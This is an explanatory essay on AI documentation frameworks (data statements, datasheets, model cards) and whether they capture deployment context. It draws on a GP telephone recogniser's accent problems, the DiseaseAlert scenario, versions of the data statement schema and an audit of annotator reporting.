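# Data statements, datasheets and model cards, and whether they can also document the application context

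## Why both the origin of data and the place of use matter

Data statements, datasheets and model cards are structured documents about the datasets and models behind artificial intelligence systems. A data statement explains why the texts or recordings in a language dataset were chosen, whose language they contain and who labelled them. A datasheet describes any kind of dataset through a set of questions and answers. A model card briefly describes a trained model's intended use, its performance for different groups of people and its limits. Research groups, mostly in the United States, proposed these and several similar documents between 2017 and 2019, and some are now part of standard practice and early technical standards.

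Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the data statement in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* to help people judge how far experimental results generalise, what biases a system might take from its data, and how to deploy software appropriately. Whether a deployment is appropriate depends on both the data and where the software will be used, but a description of a dataset covers only the data.

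### A telephone line in South Yorkshire

Some doctors' surgeries in South Yorkshire, England, now use software to answer the phone. Callers explain the problem in their own words, the software turns their speech into a written request, and a member of staff reads it and decides what to do. One such product is Emma, from the company QuantumLoopAI (Landymore, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, 2026). Healthwatch Doncaster, the local patients' watchdog, spent six months asking how well these systems were working. The most common complaint in its report, *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), was that Emma had trouble recognising the Yorkshire accent. One patient called four times without getting her answers across. At one surgery, the software could not record a patient's postcode.

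A speech recogniser is a model, a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. These examples are its training data, typically recordings of speech, each with a transcript. A collection of such data is a dataset. The transcripts are annotations, as are any other labels that people add to raw data. In Bender and Friedman's terms, annotators add these labels, speakers are the people whose language the dataset contains (even if they wrote it down), and curators choose what to include.

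Developers also set aside test data, which the model does not learn from, to measure its errors. Training data shape how the model behaves in use, while test data limit what anyone can know about that behaviour beforehand. For example, a test set without speakers from Barnsley cannot show the error rate for Barnsley speakers. The system is all the software the caller interacts with, and the recogniser is one component of it. QuantumLoopAI is the developer (EU law would call it the provider), and each surgery that uses Emma is a deployer.

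The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognisers on recordings of English speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The mean error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Both the error rates and the gaps between groups varied by recogniser. Amazon's had an error rate of 13% for ChicanX speakers and IBM's had 35%, while IBM's had the same rate, 21%, for African American and Caucasian American speakers.

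An error rate alone does not identify a cause. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how users experience such failures, attributes the gaps mainly to training data dominated by white speakers of Standard American English. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for emergency calls in Caribbean-accented English, locates the problem in the part of the recogniser that handles sounds, not the part that predicts likely words. Both explanations can be true, because the part that handles sounds also learns from recordings.

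Retraining gives more direct evidence. As *TRIDENT* recounts, Madden and colleagues collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. The large version of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, had a word error rate of 89% on Patois as it came. A smaller version, after further training on Patois, had 30%. Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results,

$$\text{WER} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269},$$

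where *M* stands for the size of the model and *D* for the amount of data. *TRIDENT* takes this to mean that more data helps more than a bigger model. The edge is slight, though: doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17%, and doubling the model cuts it by about 16%. The striking result is the drop from 89% to 30%, which a smaller model achieved once it had learned from the right speech.

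The origin of the data matters a great deal, but it cannot explain everything that happened in South Yorkshire, where much the same technology had quite different results at surgeries a few miles apart. At one it is going well. Another turned Emma off after patients who could not use it began queuing at the door before eight in the morning, and a surgery in Sheffield also gave up on its system. The surgery in Barnsley that has run one the longest had trouble with the accent, and early on, its manager wanted to stop, but six months in she said she would do it again.

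Healthwatch Doncaster attributes the difference largely to what the surgeries did. Each surgery decides how many times a caller must ask for a person before getting one, which phrases transfer the call at once, and which telephone numbers bypass the computer. Somebody also has to read the output, report mistakes and check the corrections, and the surgeries where things went well had given a member of staff that job. The evidence is limited because it consists of what patients and staff told the watchdog, and patients mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. The report contains no error rates for individual surgeries, and differences between the surgeries' patients could account for some of the variation.

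In The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, QuantumLoopAI replied that it trains Emma on a wide range of accents and dialects and that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. Even if both points are true, the reply leaves open whether the training data include broad Yorkshire speech, and how much of it. A careful description of the data could settle that. The patient at the centre of the article was recovering from a stroke. Her speech was fragmented, and she needed the speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand, but the service asked her not to use it. A description of the training data might have shown whether they included speech like hers, but it would not have mentioned the speakerphone.

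### Three kinds of bias

Machine learning engineers sometimes use "bias" for any constraint on what an algorithm can learn, without implying unfairness. The literature on documentation mostly follows *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 article by Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which defines a computer system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions must hold, so a phone line that drops calls at random is not biased, because its failures aren't systematic. Nor is a system that systematically puts callers with chest pain first, because this isn't unfair to the other callers.

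Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted such bias by its source. Pre-existing bias has its roots in society and enters the system from there. Bender and Friedman give the example of sentiment-scoring software that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. The software had learned its word associations from web text, where "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. The investigator could explain this bias mainly from the data's origin, by knowing that the associations came from general web text and what such text is like.

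Technical bias comes from design decisions that look neutral, such as the order in which an algorithm processes its data. Emma's spelling rule seems to be an example. When the software cannot make out a word, it may have the caller spell it in the phonetic alphabet, with "M for Mike". The rule has a sound reason, since a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But as Healthwatch Doncaster points out, the burden falls mostly on callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English.

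Emergent bias arises when people use a system in a context it wasn't designed for, for instance with a different population. Bender and Friedman illustrate it with an invented case. A university hospital in the American Upper Midwest builds DiseaseAlert, which scans local Twitter posts for signs of infectious disease. It works well, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The American team helps install it and points it at posts from Abuja, but the results are poor, and physicians order unnecessary tests. The fault lies in a third-party component that identifies the language of each post. Its developers trained it only on highly edited American and British English, so it classes many of the Nigerian posts as "not English" and discards them before the analysis.

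The component was the same in the Midwest and in Abuja. The bias came from a mismatch between its training data, which was highly edited American and British English, and the way people in Abuja write. Neither is defective in itself, and the bias would go away if someone retrained the component on different data or used the system only in the Midwest. To find an emergent bias, someone therefore has to compare the dataset with the setting. Studying only one of them is not enough, however thorough the dataset's description. In the scenario, the computing staff at the Abuja hospital could have made this comparison, because they knew what local posts looked like and lacked only a description of the component's training data.

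The boundary between emergent and pre-existing bias is less firm than the definitions suggest. Bender and Friedman class it as emergent bias when a recogniser works better for people who resemble the speakers in its training data. It could equally be called pre-existing, because whose speech gets recorded depends a lot on social standing. Which label fits depends on what the developer designed the system for, and a company that sells to surgeries across England can hardly call Yorkshire a new setting. This is one reason to write down a system's intended use, meaning the purposes, users and conditions for which the developer considers it suitable. Without that, people can argue indefinitely about whether a given setting is new.

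### What counts as context

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on testing language models for harmful output, distinguishes between kinds of context. It defines textual context as the length of the text being evaluated and of whatever the model received before it, such as a prompt. For example, "They should all be killed" looks vicious on its own but harmless after a sentence about software experiments that have a bug in them.

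Application context is what people use the model for and how they deploy it, including the surrounding software and the user's experience. Wording that is acceptable in a news summary may be out of place in a customer service chat. Social context includes culture, geography and history, as well as user attributes such as language or ease with technology. Rauh and colleagues add that harmful output is hard to characterise without some application in mind.

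The definitions were written for text generators, but they fit the telephone line well enough. The textual context is what the caller has already said in the call. The application context includes the speakerphone instruction, the bypass list and the member of staff who reads each request. The social context includes the Yorkshire accent and the number of patients without a smartphone.

A surgery knows its patients far better than QuantumLoopAI can. Each knows only part of the application context, and some parts can be unknown to both. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that a caller who mentions having no smartphone or internet is not automatically put through to a person, although a surgery can arrange this. Most surgeries had never thought to check whether such callers reach a person.

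### The early proposals and their models

The groups that proposed documentation between 2017 and 2019 all borrowed from older kinds of paperwork outside computing. The table follows the overview in *Data Statements* by McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024).

| Document | What it describes | Modelled on |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Language datasets: their design and the people represented in them | Descriptions of participants in medical and social research, including psychology |
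| Datasheet | Datasets of any kind, in detail, for experts | Datasheets for electronic components |
| Data Nutrition Label | Datasets, in brief, for experts and lay readers | Nutrition labels on food |
| Nutrition labels for data and models | Datasets and models, with automatically calculated information | Nutrition labels on food |
| Model card | Trained models: type, use case, and how performance varies | TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline for prediction models |
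| FactSheet | A model or service: purpose, measurements, creation and deployment | Suppliers' declarations of conformity, as in telecoms and transport |

The type of document a framework is modelled on affects what a reader can expect to find. Bender and Friedman draw on CONSORT, a guideline for reporting clinical trials that 70 medical journals had endorsed and that includes an item on participants' eligibility criteria. A physician reads those criteria and considers whether a patient resembles the people in the trial. The trial report isn't expected to describe that patient. A data statement likewise doesn't describe the setting where the data will be used, so it works only if the reader knows that setting and makes the comparison. An electronics datasheet goes further by giving a component's operating limits and suitable uses. The FactSheet is the only document in the table whose stated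 scope includes the deployment process, although a later revision of the Data Nutrition Label added a part on intended uses.

Other proposals started from the place of use. Bender and Friedman cite three calls, from 2016 to 2018, for algorithmic impact statements modelled on environmental ones, which deal with a particular project on a particular site. All three proposed including information about the data, but none specified how to provide it. Bender and Friedman offered the data statement to fill that gap. The data statement would then be one part of a larger document about the system and its effects, and would not need to cover the setting where the system is used.

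Later work still focused mostly on data and models. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that proposed some form of documentation. It classed 41% of the forms as concerned with data, 37% with models, 19% with whole systems and their operating context, and 4% with usage, a category that contained a single publication. Developers made up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%. The share for usage may be small partly because the search included data cards, model cards and system cards by name but not usage cards. The search terms are less likely to explain the focus on developers, which matters here because a deployer often has to compare the data with the setting where the system will be used.

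The same questions apply to each of these documents and to the laws that now require some of them. What information does it contain about where the data came from and whose language or lives they represent? Which kinds of bias could it help someone detect? Does it cover the application context, and if so, is that an actual place of use or only the one the developer had in mind? Who writes it, and when, given that a curator cannot know which hospital will rely on a dataset five years later? What effect has it been shown to have? Bender and Friedman acknowledged in 2018 that they could not answer the last question. They wrote that the impact of data statements would emerge only through practice, and they offered scenarios like DiseaseAlert as plausible stories, not predictions.

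## Data statements for language datasets

Bender and Friedman observed in 2018 that natural language processing researchers who presented a new dataset generally named its source and language and described the labelling carefully, but very rarely described the speakers in any detail. Researchers who reused someone else's dataset often left out more. Surveys of two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language under study, which always appeared to be English.

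Bender and Friedman designed the data statement to fill this gap with a fixed set of headings, which they call elements. The 2018 version has nine. They and Angelina McMillan-Major expanded the set to 15 in 2021, and Bender and McMillan-Major expanded it to 17 in 2024.

### The nine elements of 2018

The curation rationale explains which texts the curators included and what they were trying to achieve. Readers can use it to infer what other kinds of text a system trained on the data might handle. This matters most for datasets too large for anyone to read through.

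The language variety element consists of a BCP-47 code and a prose description. BCP-47 is an internet standard for labelling languages, in which en-US stands for American English. The description might be "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California", and it holds most of the useful detail. A dataset for a British telephone line could carry the code en-GB whether it held recordings of newsreaders or of people from Barnsley, and a doctor's surgery in South Yorkshire could tell which only from the description.

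The speaker demographic covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers, and whether any of them have disordered speech (speech affected by a physical condition). Bender and Friedman chose these items because linguists have found that pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with them. A reader can compare the list with the people a system will serve. The item on disordered speech is relevant to the stroke patient who struggled with Emma.

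The annotator demographic contains much the same facts about the people who labelled the data and those who wrote their instructions, plus any training in linguistics or another relevant field. Readers can use it to tell whose judgement the labels reflect. This matters because two people may disagree about whether a joke is an insult, and a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's view.

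The speech situation covers the time and place, the intended audience, and whether people spoke, signed or wrote, whether they followed a script, and whether they interacted live. People talk differently to friends, strangers, children and machines, so somebody planning a telephone service would want to know whether the recordings came from real calls or from volunteers reading sentences aloud. Text characteristics are genre and topic, which both affect vocabulary and structure. Someone who knows that a dataset consists of news reports can expect a system trained on it to have trouble with chat messages.

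Recording quality covers the equipment and the surroundings. Bender and Friedman wrote one of their two sample statements for 49 video interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. They report high-definition equipment, offices that were not soundproof, and some background noise. A reader could infer that the sound is clearer than on a mobile phone in a busy street but less clear than in a studio.

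An element called "other" covers anything the rest leave out, such as the demographics of the curators. Finally, if the curators built the dataset from older ones, a provenance appendix includes the data statements of those sources, so that readers can see the earlier rounds of selection as well as the latest.

None of the nine elements covers where a system trained on the data will run or who will use it. The curation rationale comes closest, but it covers only the curators' goals in choosing texts. Bender and Friedman connected data statements to deployment by specifying where they should appear. They wanted the full version, or long form, in every paper that presents a new dataset and in the documentation of every language system, where it would cover the training, tuning and test data. Papers that use an existing dataset would include a short form, a summary of 60 to 100 words that points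 to the long form. This means repeating facts about well-known datasets, which Bender and Friedman accepted because they wanted researchers to reconsider each time whether the data suited the purpose. The data need not fit ideally, as long as the researchers report the limits.

### A statement for hate speech tweets

The other sample statement describes a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy gathered to study how to detect hate speech automatically. Bender and Friedman wrote the statement about two years after the dataset came out, based on conversations with Waseem, who then reviewed and approved it.

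The curation rationale is the most revealing part. To get a high proportion of hate speech, the researchers searched Twitter for contentious terms. They asked feminist groups on Facebook for a first list, read the resulting tweets for more terms, and added others by intuition. They also collected the timelines of some people who often used the terms. The final list included "gamergate", "notallmen", "islam terrorism" and "MKR" (*My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show).

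These choices shaped the content. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to the show. The racist tweets were mainly about Islam, and the sexist ones were mostly about the show or came from people who made sexist statements while claiming not to be sexist. A company that knew only that this was a "hate speech dataset" could train a moderation tool on it without realising that it contained many sexist tweets about a cookery programme and rather few racist tweets on subjects other than Islam.

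Waseem used two groups of annotators to find out whether models did better with labels from experts or from crowdworkers, who are people hired online for small tasks. The 1,065 crowdworkers lived mainly in Europe, South America and North America, and no other information about them is available. Waseem recruited the 16 experts, 13 women and 3 men aged between 20 and 40, for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which examines how sexism, racism and other kinds of disadvantage combine. Twelve of the experts had Danish as their only native language, and only one had English as a native language.

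Bender and Friedman report that nearly all the experts who decided whether Australian and American tweets were hateful had learned English as a second language, but they leave readers to draw the conclusion. These experts may well have known the theory better than most native speakers and still missed some slang or irony. A researcher who found odd labels in the data would at least know to check whether the experts' language background was the cause.

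A good deal is missing from the statement. The tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, and nobody asked their owners for personal details. The statement only estimates that the writers probably included both younger and older adults, that most were likely to identify as white, and that most but not all spoke English natively. Readers can judge the estimates of age and ethnicity because the statement gives their basis, which is general information about Twitter's users and the curators' impressions of the tweets. It has no direct information on the writers' gender or social class. The dataset contains at least mainstream Australian and American English, but any other varieties are unknown. Even the figures for the experts' social class account for only 14 of the 16 experts.

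Bender and Friedman argue that writing "not available" is more informative than leaving the information out. That holds here, because a hospital or company in Abuja could see at once that nobody had established whether the data contained any Nigerian English, and would have a reason to test before relying on it.

The short form, at about 70 words, gives the number of tweets, the high proportion of hate speech, the main regions and the two groups of annotators. It omits the search terms, the television show and the dominance of Islam as a topic, which a deployer would arguably need most. It also describes Australia and North America as "well represented", whereas the long form states only that both kinds of English occur, so someone who read only the short form would get a more confident picture than the evidence supports.

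### What a deployer could do with a statement

Bender and Friedman's fullest argument for the effort of writing data statements is the DiseaseAlert scenario, in which the language identifier works poorly for the Abuja hospital. The American developers find the cause only after the hospital complains of damage to its reputation and they investigate at length. Bender and Friedman argue that with a data statement for every component, the hospital could have asked for a different identifier, or for retraining, before launch.

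For this to work, somebody has to write a statement for each component, including any that the developer took from a third party, and the developer has to pass them all on. The hospital's staff also need to know what each component does. A description of the identifier's training data would not reveal that DiseaseAlert discards every post the identifier classes as "not English" before the analysis begins. This feature of the software turned a weakness in one component into a failure of the whole system. The scenario therefore implicitly depends on other documentation that is good enough for the staff to see why the identifier matters.

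Bender and Friedman present data statements as "critical enabling infrastructure", not as a cure for bias. They borrow a comparison from Friedman's earlier work on disabled people in employment. Designers cannot make an employer hire disabled people, but designers who fail to make workplace computers accessible have already shut them out.

Having many data statements would also help show which communities lack datasets. In a scenario set in 2022, several national funding bodies compare the existing statements with surveys of spoken languages, list the communities without datasets, and pay for new ones. McMillan-Major and colleagues report that Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski did something similar on a small scale in 2020, using data statements to explore the gaps in existing collections in a review of training data on abusive language.

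### Time, privacy and exclusion

Bender and Friedman estimate that a data statement takes no more than two to three hours to write. The estimate comes from their two samples, and Friedman herself supplied the information for the Rwanda interviews. It applies only when the writer already has the facts. Collecting them can take much longer when there are many speakers and annotators, and a project that asks people for demographic details may need an ethics review it could otherwise have avoided. Data statements also give readers more to read. Bender and Friedman expect all this to take far fewer resources than repairing a biased system after launch, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

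Privacy limits how much a data statement can contain, because the more precisely it describes a small group, the easier it is to identify someone in it. Bender and Friedman suggest asking speakers and annotators for permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. Even their own sample statement breaks its 16 experts down by ethnicity and native language, and several categories contain only one person. The conflict is greatest for small language communities. Existing datasets often leave them out, so a deployer would particularly want to know about them, but a detailed description puts their members most at risk.

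They also worry about what could happen if data statements succeeded. In another scenario, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, proposes in 2026 to make them compulsory in research papers. Two years later it adopts a standard with fixed fields and strict rules, partly so that software can compare datasets. The number of papers from under-represented regions soon drops, because editors reject them without review for missing or inadequate statements. Researchers everywhere also produce fewer new datasets, because reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier. The association responds with a mentoring service and considers relaxing the standard.

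Bender and Friedman concluded that data statements should be widely used before they are standardised, and that mentoring should be in place from the start. They recommended that conferences and journals eventually require the short form, and that the long form eventually become compulsory in the documentation of systems from universities, companies and governments.

### The 2020 workshop and Version 2

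To find out how the schema worked for other people, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major organised a workshop at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC) in May 2020. Because of the pandemic, it ran online, for two hours a day over three days. The 38 participants came from 16 countries, including Argentina, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, although Europe and the United States were overrepresented. They brought 29 datasets. Just over half contained varieties of English, and others were in languages such as Basque, Javanese and Yoruba. The contents ranged from tweets to proverbs.

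Participants worked in small groups. One person acted as the interviewer and turned each element into a question, and someone who knew the dataset answered and drafted the text. Other participants then reviewed the drafts. Two of the organisers later went through the worksheets and recorded discussions to see where people had difficulty.

Some of the problems came from the schema itself. Participants put introductory facts in the curation rationale because it came first, so the organisers added a header and an executive summary before it. Several participants used the recording quality element for problems unrelated to audio recording, such as errors in scanned text, unreliable access to online platforms, and broken links. The organisers renamed it "capture quality" and widened it to cover all such technical sources of bias. The schema was designed for one language, but participants with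 translation data had two to describe. In the discussions, participants also proposed a glossary and new elements on preprocessing, limitations, metadata and ethical review.

The team then compared its draft with the datasheet, question by question, and made only five further changes, all to the descriptions of elements. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) presents the final schema with detailed advice. The table compares the three versions.

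| Version 1 (2018) | Version 2 (2021) | Version 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| – | Header | Header |
| – (separate short form) | Executive summary | Executive summary |
| Curation rationale | Curation rationale | Curation rationale |
| Provenance appendix | Documentation for source datasets | Documentation for source datasets |
| Language variety | Language varieties | Language varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Speaker demographic | Language user demographic |
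| Annotator demographic | Annotator demographic | Annotator demographic |
| Speech situation; text characteristics | Speech situation and text characteristics | Linguistic situation and text characteristics |
| – | Preprocessing and data formatting | Preprocessing and data formatting |
| Recording quality | Capture quality | Capture quality |
| – | Limitations | Limitations |
| – | Metadata | Metadata |
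| – | Disclosure and ethical review | Disclosure and ethical review |
| – | – | Distribution |
| – | – | Maintenance |
| Other | Other | Other |
| – | Glossary | Glossary |

The guide's advice fills in much that the 2018 paper left open. Bender and colleagues tell writers to start the statement before collecting data, to publish it in both the language of the dataset and a widely spoken one, and to make it public even when the data are confidential. If speakers have not described themselves, writers should estimate their characteristics from studies of a larger population. Bender and colleagues advise against shortcuts such as using software to guess people's gender from their names. For small groups they recommend ranges, which the 2018 breakdown of the 16 experts did not use.

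Two of the new rules show how hard it can be to trace where language came from. When a dataset derives from a chain of earlier ones, the statement now links only to the immediate source, so a reader who wants the full history has to follow the links back. If an earlier curator wrote no documentation, the reader can't trace the history any further. For a dataset made up entirely of machine-generated text, writers should describe the people whose language was used to train the generator, if that information is available. A curator who used a company's model may be unable to get it.

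The 2021 guide covers use more than the 2018 schema did, mostly in the reasons it gives for each element. For several elements, including language varieties, speakers and annotators, the stated aim is to let readers and later adopters of the technology judge whether the data suit an intended use. The statement has no field for the reader's intended use, but curators can address use in two elements. The curation rationale now covers the task or research question that the dataset was meant to address, and the limitations can include precautions for future users.

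The workshop's participants were all language technology practitioners except for one legal scholar, and it was not set up to find out what deployers need. McMillan-Major and colleagues list other groups with a stake in data statements, including people who choose systems for an organisation, the doctors, judges or loan officers who act on the output, and people who are affected by a system but never use it. They write that their work so far has mainly addressed dataset creators. They also list as open questions how readable data statements are for people without technical training, and what evidence there is that the statements reduce bias.

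Some workshop participants wanted software to write data statements, or at least to read them. McMillan-Major and colleagues resisted both. They argue that writing a good statement requires thinking about the data, and that automation distances the writer from the dataset. They also argue that a format designed for machines would be harder for people to read. They made an exception for the BCP-47 language codes, which would let software list which languages have datasets and which have none.

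The three authors also considered whether the schema could describe other kinds of data. Each took one kind (images for detecting motion, sensor readings for self-driving vehicles, or electrical signals from the brain) and went through the elements. They agreed that 11 of the 15 would carry over with little or no change, but that language varieties, speaker demographic, annotator demographic, and speech situation and text characteristics would not. These four contain most of the detail about people and circumstances, so adapting the schema to another kind of data would mean rebuilding the part that matters most for emergent bias.

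### Version 3 and the communities behind the data

McMillan-Major continued the work in a 2023 dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design: Learning from Deaf and Indigenous Communities*. The dissertation made data statements a tool for planning a dataset as well as describing a finished one, and involved the communities whose language it contains in both. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) turned this approach into Version 3 in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*.

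Many of the revisions are small wording changes with practical consequences. "Speakers" became "language users", which suits people who sign better. Communities now decide which demographic categories are appropriate, whereas Version 2 called for locally appropriate ones without specifying who should choose them. The header has room for each contributor's role, and curators should ask community partners how they want to be credited. The advice on anonymising video includes a warning that blurring faces can remove part of a signed message, because signers use their faces to convey meaning. Restricting access to the recordings may then protect people better.

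The two new elements are distribution and maintenance. Some of their content, such as the licence and the list of known errors, previously came under metadata. Maintenance covers who looks after the dataset, how users learn that it is out of date or no longer available, and how long the curators may keep people's data. McMillan-Major and Bender also recommend a process for removing people's data at their request, which none of the earlier versions included.

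The distribution section of a data statement comes closer to covering deployment than the sections before it. It covers who may have the data, on what conditions, and for which uses. The guide advises curators to consider which uses to forbid as well as which to allow, and to involve the people affected in deciding whether outsiders may use the data for research, legal proceedings, technical development or commercial products. For data of cultural value, the guide points to licences that communities have developed with their collaborators, such as the Kaitiakitanga License from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand.

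Stating how data may be used is still different from describing where a system will be used. A surgery could learn from the distribution element that the recordings behind a product could not be used commercially. It would not learn whether a recogniser trained on them works well with a speakerphone, and the dataset's curators could hardly tell it. Version 3 gave a say to the people whose language goes into a system, but not to the organisations that later use the system.

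### Whether researchers describe their annotators

McMillan-Major and colleagues note that in 2021 and 2022 the machine learning conference NeurIPS recommended that datasets in its dedicated track come with a datasheet, a data statement or a data nutrition label. One element of the data statement schema covers annotators, and a study of annotators provides evidence on actual reporting habits.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the ACL's conferences and one of its journals. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". Because one paper may describe several annotation tasks with different annotators, they examined each task separately, for a total of 2,667. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To check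 the model, 12 researchers did the same by hand for a separate set of 41 papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two of the researchers had agreed with each other beforehand (79.2%).

The results differ widely by type of information:

| Information about the annotation | Share of tasks where papers report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
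| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for the task | 18.7% |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also describe pay and demographics as substantially underreported. None of the 41 papers they coded by hand reported the annotators' political orientation, and very few reported their country of origin. The figure for guidelines is the least reliable in the table, because the human coders often disagreed about whether published instructions were complete enough to count.

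If anything, these rates overstate how much the field reports, because the search terms favour papers that emphasise their annotation and some of the coding rules are generous. For example, a paper that describes its annotators as experts is counted as reporting their education. However, researchers may have trained and paid their annotators well without mentioning it.

Annotators' backgrounds matter most when they judge something like hate speech, sexism or humour. Papers on such subjects reported demographics and native language somewhat more often than other papers, but fewer than 35% stated whether the annotators were native speakers, and their overall reporting was no better. For the hate speech tweets, native language was the detail that showed that a mostly Danish group had labelled English text.

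To follow the trend, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task *t* a score,

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|},$$

where *A* is the set of details that apply to the task and *R* is the set of those that the paper reports. A paper with a single annotator loses nothing for omitting a measure of agreement between annotators, for instance. For subjective tasks, *A* also includes age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

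The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the ACL introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethical considerations. If the checklist had changed habits, the score should have jumped that year or climbed faster afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested for both by extending the earlier trend and comparing it with the later scores. They found a modest step up in 2022 followed by slower growth than before, and they see no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

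That does not prove the checklist useless. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and some authors could have changed their practices before it appeared, because NeurIPS had introduced the checklist on which it was based a year earlier. An average can also hide opposite movements in different kinds of research. Researchers increasingly use annotators to evaluate the output of models, and they document this work less fully than the creation of datasets, which would lower the average. This shift cannot be the full explanation, however, because the scores for both kinds of work levelled off at about the same time.

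The audit is even less closely connected to data statements, since it did not count them or cover speakers. Its form omits annotators' race and social class, which the data statement schema has included since 2018. The audit also excludes LREC, which hosted the 2020 workshop, because that community concentrates on language resources and has its own reporting culture. If data statements have changed practice, LREC is one of the likelier places to find that change.

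## Datasheets for datasets and machine-readable dataset records

Data statements were designed for language data, but developers also train models on X-rays, photographs and sales records. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for datasets of every kind. The people who build a dataset answer the document's questions, which should make them think about their choices, and their answers should help others decide whether to use the data.

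Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about two years. They filled in datasheets for two well-known datasets, tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, and had lawyers review the questions. The teams were more likely to answer questions about law and ethics when these were not in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a plain yes or no. After hearing from the lawyers, they replaced questions about whether the data complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts, which an engineer can answer without making a legal judgement.

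### Fifty questions

The final version has 50 questions in seven sections, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Section | One of its questions | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" | The original task, and who paid for the work |
| Composition | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | What the data contain and what is missing |
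| Collection process | "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" | How the maker chose and obtained the data, and whether people agreed |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | "Was the 'raw' data saved in addition to the preprocessed/cleaned/labeled data?" | Whether the processing rules out some tasks |
| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Past uses, possible uses and known dangers |
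| Distribution | "When will the dataset be distributed?" | Who can get the data, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" | Who corrects mistakes and what happens to old versions |

Dataset makers should read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, and answer them afterwards. Reading them early matters for questions such as "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?", which come too late for someone who has already collected a million photographs. Gebru and colleagues, like McMillan-Major and colleagues, did not want software to write the answers.

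The preprocessing section helps readers judge which tasks the processed data can support. If the maker has reduced each text to counts of its words, for example, nobody can use the result for a task that depends on word order. A reader who knows this can ask for the raw text, if it still exists.

A datasheet includes less information than a data statement about the people whose language is in the data. One question is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" The maker of a collection of phone calls with no region labels could truthfully answer no, even if every caller came from Surrey. Another question is about whether a sample is representative, with geographic coverage as an example, and a careful maker might mention accents there. No question covers the annotators' backgrounds. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions when the data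 consist of language.

### Tasks the data should not serve

Gebru and colleagues added the section on uses late, after working with the product teams. In it, the dataset's maker first describes what people have already used the dataset for and says whether a list of those projects exists. The maker then suggests other tasks and explains whether anything about the data's composition, collection or processing could cause future harm, such as stereotyping or worse service for some groups. If so, the maker should say what users could do about it. Finally, the maker identifies any tasks the dataset should not be used for.

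Dataset creators can answer some of this well. For example, those who have recorded only newsreaders know that the recordings are a poor basis for a public telephone line. But Gebru and colleagues concede that dataset creators "cannot anticipate every possible use". They add that finding a bias often requires demographic labels, which creators may lack for privacy reasons.

A further difficulty is that the question is about tasks, and a dataset can suit a task in one place but not in another. In the DiseaseAlert scenario, the component had to identify the language of posts in both the American Midwest and Abuja. A datasheet that recommended the component's training data for language identification would have been right for the hospital in the Midwest but wrong for the one in Abuja. The staff in Abuja would have learned more from the composition section, if the maker had stated there that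 the data contained highly edited American and British English.

Gebru and colleagues open their paper with a warning about this kind of mismatch. But the reader has to make the comparison, as with a data statement.

### BookCorpus, six years late

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published novels and other books from the website Smashwords. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered it for a 2015 paper on matching films with the books they were based on. It then became training data for more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. The 2015 paper describes it in a few sentences and six summary statistics.

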